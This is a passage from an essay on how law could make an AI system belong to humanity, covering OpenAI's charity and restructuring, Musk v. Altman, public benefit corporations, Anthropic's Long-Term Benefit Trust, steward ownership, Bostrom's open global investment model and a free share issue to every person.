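If everyone who might benefit from a charity could sue it, more than eight billion people could sue a trust for humanity. California once avoided this problem by letting only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons (1964), its Supreme Court also let a minority of the college's trustees sue to stop the majority from changing what the college taught. The court reasoned that attorneys general can't watch every charity, and that trustees are few and have a duty to manage a charity's affairs. It still wanted to protect charities from harassing suits by the public.

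The Restatement now lists who may sue: the attorney general or another suitable official, a fellow or successor trustee, the person who created the trust, and anyone with a "special interest" in its enforcement. A resident of a charitable nursing home might have such an interest, but someone whose only connection with the trust is being human does not.

A member of the public can ask the attorney general to act, but the attorney general doesn't have to. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). The petitioners had no right to have a judge settle the matter.

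OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also has authority over it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that she represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity". Humanity therefore has a legal representative of a sort, though she was elected by a single state of about a million people.

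A state official may well do this job conscientiously, but she and other politicians have to think about their voters, who don't include the farmer in Malawi. Bonta signed his agreement with OpenAI on behalf of the people of California, and it records that the charity's assets in the state benefit them. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) praised that deal for keeping a nonprofit "focusing on Americans' best interests" in control.

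### How OpenAI's charity became a minority shareholder

OpenAI has come closer than any other major AI company to carrying out the declaration. Altman, Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded it in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with a certificate that ruled out private gain. According to the court's order, they had agreed that the foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". It had no shareholders, so the charity held title, control and benefit.

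The charity received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, but by 2017 its founders thought that building artificial general intelligence would take far more. In March 2019 they announced a for-profit subsidiary whose investors could earn a limited return. The charity moved all of its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. It would receive what was left after investors' returns reached a cap of more than $250 billion.

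Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. These investments entitled it to as much as $92 billion, and the largest part of that limit was due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. The charity formally remained in charge. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and he returned within five days.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's oversight of the business. Jennings began a review that October, and after she and Bonta intervened, OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that turned the business into a public benefit corporation under the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received about 26% of the shares, worth $130 billion according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft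 got about 27%, and employees and other investors got about 47%. The foundation also got a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

OpenAI had not listed its shares by the start of December 2026. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, when it was valued at $852 billion (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), but EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the listing has slipped to 2027. Meanwhile, the company is trying to raise up to $20 billion at a target valuation of $1.25 trillion. A 26% stake would be worth $325 billion at that valuation, though every sale of new shares reduces the foundation's percentage.

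### What the attorneys general required

The two attorneys general negotiated conditions in return for not objecting to the restructuring, and neither took it to court. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has the fullest list of these conditions.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, through special "Class N" shares | The foundation's board may give up these shares |
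| Major changes | The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell material assets | California gets 21 days' notice of a change of mission or control, but no veto |
| Safety | A committee of the foundation's board can stop the release of a model, even one that passes the company's own risk thresholds | Only two of the foundation's directors have to stay off the company's board |
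| Resources | The foundation can use the company's research, models and staff free of charge | It gets what it reasonably needs for its mission |
| Information | The company publishes a report on its mission every year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office each quarter | Readers of the report can't enforce anything |

On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's directors owe duties to its "public beneficiaries". These provisions come about as close as any legal document has to requiring the people in charge of an AI company to work for humanity.

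But the memorandum is between OpenAI and the attorney general, so members of the public can't enforce it, just as the residents of East Los Angeles couldn't enforce the job-training contracts. A sale of important technology also doesn't have to come with the 21 days' notice unless it changes who controls the company. If the foundation's board approved such a sale, the attorney general might learn of it only afterwards.

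Critics also doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman is a partial but not encouraging counterexample. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the original plan, counted 20 concessions in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). It called the outcome a substantial improvement but still found it contrary to the charitable mission.

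### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued it in federal court in August 2024. He argued that his donations had created a trust that obliged OpenAI to stay a nonprofit. Four of his original 26 claims were left for trial: breach of charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud and unjust enrichment. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that a museum may open a gift shop, but the shop "can't loot the museum and sell the Picassos" (The Next Web).

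The judge was unsure from the start whether a trust existed. In March 2025 she refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring because the question "remains a toss-up", as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports. She added that if there was a trust, the balance of fairness would favour Musk.

OpenAI then argued that Musk couldn't sue because he had given through another charity, YC.org, and through donor-advised funds, which take legal ownership of a donation and then usually pass it on as the donor suggests. It also argued that an unrestricted gift to a charity doesn't create a trust that the donor can enforce. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, had made a similar point to Fortune (2025), comparing a donor to a parent who can't choose a grown child's career.

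In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that Musk did have standing. She relied on the Restatement and on a California case in which a donor who had endowed a professorship at UCLA was allowed to sue when the university didn't fill it as agreed. It made no difference that intermediaries had made the donations to OpenAI, since Musk had recommended them. She left for trial the question of whether he had given the money on the condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit.

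Musk asked the court to make OpenAI and Microsoft pay $150 billion to OpenAI's charitable arm and to remove Altman and Brockman (Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that he had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims (OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026)).

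Musk had three years to sue for fraud from when he discovered it or should have discovered it, so his claim was in time only if he neither knew nor should have known of the fraud before August 2021. But Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018, and in September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk replied that he learned the full extent of the change only in 2023.

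The jury answered only the questions about time limits, according to The Decoder (2026). The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's assets were in a charitable trust, whether moving them into a business breached the trust, or what a court should do if it did. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by December 2026. The decision on donor standing remains one federal trial judge's reading of California law, which California courts don't have to follow.

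An attorney general may have more time to sue than Musk did, because California law generally gives its attorney general ten years to bring claims over charitable assets. Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, but the memorandum reserves all his rights. He seems unlikely to use them against a deal he negotiated.

### Whether charity law protected humanity's interest

The case for charity law is that it has constrained a company that wanted to escape it. OpenAI's management proposed to remove the charity from control, and two state officials made it drop the plan. A charity with a legal duty to benefit humanity now appoints the directors of one of the world's leading AI companies. Its stake in the company was worth nearly a thousand times what donors had given by 2020. No Windfall Clause has produced a comparable result.

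The case against a charitable trust is that a charity that once owned everything ended up with about a quarter of the shares, and nobody representing the rest of the world had a say in the price. Molo told the jury that the foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, and that they mostly worked on grants (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*).

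On ordinary assumptions, the charity gained from the restructuring, because it holds a quarter of a huge company, and an OpenAI that lived on donations would almost certainly never have been worth $130 billion. But under the old terms, investors' returns were capped and the charity was entitled to everything above the cap. The restructuring replaced those capped returns with ordinary shares, which have no limit.

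Suppose the cap was $250 billion in total. If OpenAI eventually returned $300 billion to its owners, the charity would have received $50 billion under the old terms and would receive $78 billion with its current 26% of the shares. If OpenAI returned $10 trillion, the charity would have received $9.75 trillion under the old terms and would now receive $2.6 trillion. The old terms are better for the charity whenever total returns exceed about $338 billion. The real threshold is higher, because Microsoft's limit was rising and later investors had their own limits. The charity's warrant would also recover some of the difference. Still, the charity gave up the most in the outcome its founders set it up for, where the system turns out to be transformative.

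OpenAI could reply, perhaps correctly, that investors would not have kept funding a system with capped returns. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis for financial advice, and Bonta's agreement relied on the deal being financially fair to the charity. But a conventional valuation gives little weight to an outcome as extreme as $10 trillion, and nobody argued in court that this valuation should have given it more.

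Premise 4 is therefore largely right about charitable trusts. However, under the Restatement, people with an express power to control or advise the trustee also have standing, so whoever writes the trust deed can let more people sue by granting them that power. OpenAI's founders granted it to nobody, and the only outsider whose case reached trial was a billionaire with a rival AI company. A board that wanted more than one state's attorney general to oversee humanity's system could grant such powers to public bodies in a hundred countries.

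## Company charters and trusts that protect a mission

A company can protect a mission without being controlled by a charity. The board in the thought experiment could write its declaration into the company's charter, the founding document that sets out the company's purpose and the rights attached to its shares. Unlike a press release, a charter binds directors and shareholders.

### The declaration as a charter amendment

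In Delaware, a company can normally amend its charter if its directors propose the change and a majority of the voting stock approves it. If an amendment declared that "this system now belongs to all of humanity," the company would still own the model weights, because a charter governs how a company runs itself and doesn't transfer its property. A court would probably treat the sentence as a statement of purpose.

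The board would do better to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, a form that Delaware law recognises. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires the charter of such a company to name at least one specific public benefit, meaning a positive effect on some category of people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their role as shareholders. Humanity can be that category even though it is not a legal person.

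Delaware used to require the approval of two-thirds of a company's voting stock to adopt or remove a public benefit (Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, 2019). It dropped that requirement in 2020. An ordinary majority can now adopt a public benefit and, with the board's agreement, remove it unless the charter requires a larger vote.

### What the directors owe, and to whom

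Section 365 of the statute requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. It doesn't rank or weight the three.

The statute also protects directors who strike the balance badly. A director's decision satisfies her duties to the company and its shareholders if she is informed, has no conflict of interest, and hasn't chosen something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't count as a conflict by itself. Even a director who fails this test is unlikely to pay damages, because her failure doesn't count as bad faith or disloyalty under the rules on personal liability unless she had a conflict or the charter provides otherwise.

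Suppose a company can release a model now and earn $5 billion, or spend six months testing whether the model helps people make biological weapons. Directors who have studied the evidence and have no conflict of interest could probably choose either. The law protects directors from shareholders if they put humanity first, but it gives them nearly as much protection if they put shareholders first.

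Humanity has no legal claim in either case. Under Section 365, the public benefit provisions require directors to weigh humanity's interests but create no duty to any person based on that person's interest in the public benefit. This protection is weaker than at the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe duties to its public beneficiaries.

### Whether another government could sue

Bostrom lists several ways foreign governments could influence an American AI company. For example, if the company is a public benefit corporation, they could sue in US courts when it fails to advance its mission sufficiently.

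The statute gives governments no special right to enforce the balancing duty. Under Section 367, the plaintiffs in any suit to enforce that duty must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. A foreign government can sue only as a shareholder, on the same terms as any other. Delaware's attorney general can ask a court to revoke a corporation's charter for abuse of its powers. France could ask her to do so, but she would decide whether to act.

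Bostrom also mentions that governments can buy shares, and a government that did so could sue as a shareholder. His statement is therefore true only of governments that own enough stock.

Listing a company on a stock exchange makes this route much cheaper. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, gives Anthropic an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion. A 2% stake in a private company of that size would cost $30 billion. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on November 20, so about 22,500 shares, worth roughly $2 million, would now be enough. A church or 2,000 people with $1,000 each could afford that, but the farmer in Malawi could not afford it alone.

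The board could make Bostrom's statement true by giving $2 million in shares to each of the 193 member states of the United Nations. The gift would cost $386 million, or less than 0.03% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The board should give somewhat more, because the shares must still be worth $2 million on the day a state sues.

Those states would have standing but would usually lose, because the test for directors is lenient. They would also have to follow the rules for derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The charter could help by providing that a failure to balance interests counts as disloyalty. But directors might then be personally liable for enormous sums, and few sensible people would agree to serve.

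### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public, since only shareholders can elect, remove and sue directors. To address this, the company created a trust to act as an unusual kind of shareholder.

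The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It is a purpose trust, which means it pursues an aim and has no named beneficiaries. Its aim is the same as Anthropic's. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust's main feature as a special class of shares, Class T, that can elect a gradually increasing number of directors.

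Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, and trustees now choose their own successors. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. In October 2026 the trust had four members and a vacancy, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
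- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

Only Shah remains from the original group, which also included Paul Christiano, a leading AI alignment researcher. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems fair, although such a trust may most need people who know how to run institutions.

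When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, it had five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
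| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose them if they agree. If most of the founders can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have been left at the company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

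The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it appears. One of the four needs an additional approval, and a vacancy can remove the majority. loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust had left one of its seats vacant in early October. Its directors then held three of the six filled seats, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

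### Who can change or enforce the trust

According to Anthropic's account of the trust, "failsafe" provisions let shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority is very large and rises as the trust gains power, but the account gives no percentages. After Anthropic filed to list its shares, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

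*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, raised the concern that only the company and large shareholders might be able to enforce the trust. The trust agreement, which Anthropic published in October 2026, is slightly less restrictive. According to Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the voting trustees and the holder of the founders' share can also enforce it. Other shareholders must hold at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and keep it until the case ends.

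This threshold is far higher than the $2 million needed to enforce the balancing duty. If the relevant voting shares are worth about $1 trillion, the threshold is about $100 billion, which an ordinary member of the public could not meet. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock, but its shares are non-voting, so it apparently wouldn't qualify either.

### Control without the system or its income

Claude belongs to Anthropic, not to the trust. The trust's single share would bring it no money if Anthropic paid a dividend or sold Claude for $1 trillion.

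Anthropic's trust has some control over the company, but most of it is indirect. The trust can elect and remove directors, and the directors appoint the chief executive, who runs the company. It can't order directors to vote against releasing a model, because they must exercise their own judgment and owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic doesn't expect the trust to intervene in everyday decisions.

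The trust has a few more direct powers. The company must notify it before certain major actions, including, according to loops, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the trust and the board must also both approve the company's risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks. This gives the trust a check on a tempting argument for AI developers, but only in that situation.

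Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, which were worth about $75 billion at the November 20 closing price but carry no general vote.

### Golden shares and steward ownership

Lawyers separated votes from profits long before AI companies existed. One example is the golden share, a single share that lets its holder veto certain decisions. The British government has one in Rolls-Royce, which makes nuclear reactors for submarines, and the US government received one in US Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. The American share lets the president block decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

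A golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions, could stop an AI company from selling its model weights or abandoning its mission. Investors would keep the profits, and the board would keep control of ordinary decisions. But a veto can't make a company act, for example by lowering its prices in poor countries. A government's veto may also be unlawful in some legal systems. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA broke EU rules on the free movement of capital.

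Steward ownership goes further, by giving the controlling votes to people who can't sell them for personal profit and by directing most profits back into the business or to a public purpose. Three companies have done this in different ways:

- **Zeiss.** The physicist Ernst Abbe created a foundation in 1889 that became the sole owner of the German optics company. Its statutes forbid it to sell the company.
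- **Bosch.** A charitable foundation owns about 94% of the German engineering company's shares but has no votes. A separate body holds about 93% of the votes and almost none of the shares.
- **Patagonia.** In 2022 Yvon Chouinard's family gave the clothing company's voting shares, 2% of the total, to a purpose trust. The other 98% went to an environmental nonprofit, of a type that US law doesn't limit to 20% of a business.

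Bosch divides votes and profits much like Anthropic does, but Bosch's foundation has a claim on nearly all of the profits, while Anthropic's fund has a claim on about 5%. To get as close as possible to the declaration, the board could copy Bosch and write the foundation's purpose to cover everyone alive. The company would still hold title to the AI system, but no private owner would stand between the company and the public purpose.

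These companies have shown that such arrangements can last, but they didn't have to raise nearly as much money as an AI developer does. Zeiss and Bosch could fund most of their growth from profits. Anthropic had commitments of roughly $900 billion when it listed, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. People who supply that much capital expect a return, and a foundation that kept 94% of the company would have little left to offer them.

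### OpenAI's cap on investors' returns

OpenAI tried to solve this problem in 2019 by capping investors' returns. Its first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. Later investors had lower multiples. Microsoft's limit of $92 billion was about seven times its investment.

A cap on investors' returns has an advantage over the Windfall Clause, because investors never acquire a right to the excess and nobody has to persuade a company to hand it over. Investors who doubt that the company will ever be that profitable would expect either arrangement to cost them little.

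The cap became weaker as OpenAI needed more money. The largest part of Microsoft's limit was due to grow by 20% a year from 2025. If the whole limit had grown at that rate, Microsoft could have received about $570 billion by 2035, and OpenAI would have had to be much more successful before the charity started to receive its share.

Investors eventually wanted the caps removed. A 2025 funding round led by SoftBank was worth up to $40 billion, but could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares that October. Sam Altman had told employees in May that capped profits made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong developers. Competition could keep any one company's profits below the cap, as Altman suggested, but in that case investors would have had little reason to insist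 on removing it.

### Whether shareholders should be able to remove the guardians

The main argument for charters and trusts like Anthropic's is that they work now, without a treaty or new statute, and haven't deterred investors. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and a simultaneous private sale, even though the founders and the trust can outvote all the buyers. If a board waited for governments to agree on something better, its company might build the system first.

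Some defenders also see shareholders' power to end the trust as an advantage. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the Harvard scholars Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter base this argument on Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it on the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the company's Israeli licensee. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the directors' wishes, and later spun off its ice cream business.

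Fried sees the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman, after which the directors who cared most about safety lost their seats. He expects that guardians who know investors can remove them will push the company toward safety, but not too far. He thinks Anthropic's trust is a better design than OpenAI's, though nobody has tested it under pressure.

This is a good argument about ordinary disputes, where guardians who compromise will probably achieve more than guardians who fight and lose, but it is less reassuring about transformative AI. Suppose the trust's directors refuse to release a model that could earn shareholders $500 billion, because they think it might cause a catastrophe. The trust matters most in that situation, but shareholders also have the strongest reason to abolish it. The founders might stand by the trust, but then humanity's protection would depend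 on the judgment of seven people it didn't choose. Fried and Reiter's evidence is also thin, since they count only three companies that have given guardians this kind of power over investors.

Critics would still object to a permanent trust, because no outsider can enforce it and the trustees choose their own successors. Trustees with permanent control of a transformative AI system could be worse than trustees whom shareholders can remove. Making the trust harder to abolish would therefore help only if people outside the company also gained some power over the trustees.

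Premise 4 is right about existing arrangements, but drafters could let outsiders enforce such arrangements, as they could with a charitable trust. A charter could even give a public body the right to elect directors. Anthropic's listing suggests that investors would tolerate this, since they paid $83 a share for stock that can't outvote seven founders. They would have wanted to know who was on the body, but they might have paid much the same if one that people around the world helped to choose had held the controlling votes.

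## Giving every person shares

People could hold shares in the company themselves instead of relying on a body that sits above the directors. Suppose the board treats its declaration as a decision to issue shares to every living person. Each recipient is already a legal person who can own a share, vote it and collect its dividends. The shares would also give people a stake in the company's chips, contracts and future models, which a copy of this year's weights wouldn't.

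None of the five premises rules out giving every person shares in the company that owns the system. The company would still hold title, but if everyone alive owned the company equally, it would be pedantic to deny that the system belonged to humanity. The difficulties are mostly practical, and they depend on whether people buy the shares or get them free.

### Open global investment

Bostrom's open global investment model relies on people buying shares. One or more companies develop artificial general intelligence, investors anywhere can buy into them, and the host government regulates the companies but promises not to seize them. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo" and offers it, without high conviction, as an option to compare with others. He intends it for the period before superintelligence. Once superintelligence arrives, governments may need something quite different.

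In his main example, anyone can buy shares with one vote each. The company might sell shares with more votes only to citizens of countries that agree to a framework for responsible AI. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, organisations with a duty to benefit all of humanity would also own a significant part of the company.

Investors would worry most that the US government will take over the company once it becomes valuable enough. Bostrom suggests that political leaders pledge not to do so, and that the company place some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, beyond the reach of a seizure. His most unusual safeguard uses cryptographic keys. For example, 30 countries could each hold a key, and the American data centres would run only while at least 11 of those countries kept sending signed messages. Shutting down the data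 centres would then require at least 20 countries to stay silent. It's hard to imagine a US president agreeing to this. Bostrom also expects wealthy and powerful shareholders, in America and elsewhere, to defend the company.

He argues that property rights are a sturdier foundation than a new international institution. During the Second World War, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war unless both decided to stop, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which cut Britain off from the technology. American courts will not enforce even a ratified treaty if a later Act of Congress overrides it. The US Constitution, by contrast, requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes, including foreign shareholders.

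The argument for giving every person shares is good on money but weaker on control. Bostrom mentions the Black Hills of South Dakota, which the US guaranteed to the Sioux in 1868 and seized less than ten years later. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the tribe about $100 million. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Shareholders in a nationalised AI company might likewise get a payment, perhaps decades late, and lose their say in what the system does. Bostrom also acknowledges that the US has frozen foreigners' assets during national security crises, which is when a rival country would most want its shares to be safe. Mowshowitz, in *AI #132 Part 2*, asks how anyone would make the shares secure, and thinks the stronger corporate governance that Bostrom's proposal calls for is also missing.

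### The Gini comparison

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread ownership of AI less unequally than a project owned by the US government, even though rich people own most of the world's shares. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at about 0.90 to 0.92 for world stock ownership and about 0.96 for a US government project.

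The Gini coefficient is one minus twice the area under a curve that shows what fraction of the total the poorest 10%, 20% and so on own together. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people. If they own the project equally and nobody else owns any of it, the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then rises in a straight line. The triangle under it has an area of ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

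The figure for stock ownership is much less certain, because Bostrom based it on an estimate of 0.889 for all wealth rather than on data about who owns shares. He raised that estimate a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the US, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of public equities but only about 35% of total wealth.

The size of that adjustment matters. If a fraction *f* of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, then the coefficient for the whole world is

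1 − *f*(1 − *g*).

Suppose a fifth of the world's people own shares, directly or through pensions, and the coefficient among them is 0.8. The coefficient for the whole world is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, the same as for the US state project. To get 0.91, the coefficient among owners would have to be only 0.55, which is hard to reconcile with how concentrated American shareholdings are. So Bostrom's comparison could easily be a tie.

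The Gini coefficient also doesn't show whether the poorest people get anything. The poorest half of the world owns almost no shares, so a farmer in Malawi starts with nothing under either model. Bostrom argues that she could gain indirectly, because charities, religious organisations and national funds could buy shares for people like her, and governments would tax the profits. But he points out that the taxes would go mainly to the country where the company is incorporated. A US state project could also share its income through foreign aid, so a fair comparison would have to assume equal generosity under both models.

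Open investment would still spread ownership across more countries than "a US project or a private company", the comparison Bostrom intends. A middle-class family in Brazil or Indonesia could buy a few shares, whereas a US state project would exclude them. But on Bostrom's own figures, a small free issue of shares would reduce inequality as much as his whole model does. If a company gave 5% of its shares to everyone equally, the farmer would own something, and the overall coefficient would fall to about 0.91 if the other 95% had a coefficient of 0.96.

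### Objections to open investment

*Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises the online discussion that followed Bostrom's paper. The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the model rewards founders and early investors for increasing the risk of a global catastrophe. He had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic at a $1 billion valuation, partly because he didn't want to encourage another AI company. When he wrote this in 2025, Anthropic was planning to raise money at 170 times that valuation.

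Bostrom replied that people had invested under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on the largest fortunes, such as an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. A threshold that high would exempt almost every founder. Wei Dai's objection seems a strong reason not to admire the model, but it also applies to the present system, and a government could tax these gains more heavily under open investment.

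Other critics doubted that governments would keep their promises to investors. China limits foreign investment and has a good deal of control over its companies, and the US may not be able to bind a future president. Bostrom answered that this makes the model less likely to happen but no less desirable if it does. He also pointed to the strong demand for American bonds as evidence that investors still trust US financial commitments.

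Critics also noted that the model does little about rogue AI or misuse and doesn't build toward a pause in development. Bostrom thinks governments could add rules on most of these problems, though he agrees that someone who wants a pause should prefer a different plan. He argues that there would be two chances to stop a dangerous project, because the company and its host government could each block it. However, new investment also pays for faster development, which a free share issue wouldn't do because it raises no money.

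### One free share each

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and has 8.2 billion shares, worth about $122 each. It issues another 8.2 billion and gives one to each person alive. The company is still worth $1 trillion, so each share is now worth about $61, and the existing shareholders have lost $500 billion. They would normally have to vote to authorise so many new shares, and a shareholder who objected could sue over a gift of that size. A smaller issue would be much easier to pass.

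| Part of the company that people receive | Value per person if the company is worth $1 trillion | Yearly dividend per person if it pays out 2% of that value | Value per person if the company is worth $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.10 | $0.12 | $610 |
| 50% | $61 | $1.22 | $6,100 |
| All of it | $122 | $2.44 | $12,200 |

At today's valuations, giving everyone shares would be mostly symbolic, and sending someone $1.22 might cost more than that. The shares would matter if the system turned out to be transformative. Under the Windfall Clause, a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would pay about $31 a person. If people owned half of that company and it paid out all its profits, they would each get about $146 a year.

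Shares would also give people standing to sue. If the company were a listed public benefit corporation, about 33,000 people with one $61 share each would together hold the $2 million in stock needed to enforce the directors' balancing duty in court.

### Reaching eight billion shareholders

The company would have to find everyone and make sure nobody claimed twice. Roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity. World, a project Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to establish that each is a different person, but regulators in Kenya and Spain have ordered it to stop collecting the scans. A looser check would allow fraud, and if 1% of claims were false, 82 million shares would go to people who didn't exist.

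Parents would have to manage their children's shares, and some would spend the money. People born after the issue would get nothing unless they inherited a share. About 130 million people are born each year, so after ten years roughly one person in seven would have been left out. The company could keep issuing shares to newborns, but existing holders would have to accept the dilution.

Securities law creates further problems. US law generally requires a company to register shares that it offers for value. In 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission treated several internet giveaways of "free stock" as sales because recipients had to sign up and provide personal details. Someone who has their iris scanned in exchange for a share may be giving value in the same way. A listed company could register the issue in the US, but it would also face securities, tax and currency rules in about 200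 other jurisdictions. Some recipients might owe tax on shares they hadn't requested.

Under US sanctions, the company would need a licence to send shares to most people in Cuba, Iran and North Korea, more than 100 million in all. Bostrom recognises that even ordinary foreign investment might need special waivers. Giving everyone equal shares would automatically satisfy his 20% limit, since the populations of India and China would each hold less than a fifth of the total. But Americans together would hold only 4.2%, and a government that regards AI as a military technology might not let people abroad hold a majority of the votes.

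Most people probably wouldn't vote. Suppose the public owns half of the company but only 4% of people vote, while the existing shareholders vote 90% of their shares. The public would then cast only about 4% of all votes cast. Investment funds could cast the unused votes, as they already do for many small savers. Bostrom cites an estimate that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street together control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies. He compares this to representative democracy, where voters also delegate decisions. The comparison overstates the similarity, because savers often choose a fund for its low fees and don't elect the people who run it.

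### What Russians did with their vouchers

Russia's privatisation programme of the 1990s is the most useful evidence on what people do with free shares. According to *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993), 150 million Russians could each collect a voucher from a local savings bank for 25 roubles, or about 5 cents, starting in October 1992. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, and the holder could exchange it for shares at an auction, put it in an investment fund, or sell it. Russians had collected almost 97% of the vouchers by the end of January 1993, so the government distributed them remarkably well, though it was dealing with only one country and could use existing banks.

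Many Russians then sold their vouchers. The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization* reported a poll from the programme's last month in which 30% had sold their vouchers for cash, 46% had invested them, 12% had given them away and 12% had done nothing. The journalist Paul Klebnikov told Multinational Monitor that most people sold immediately for about $7, the price of two bottles of cheap vodka, but the poll suggests that "most" is an exaggeration.

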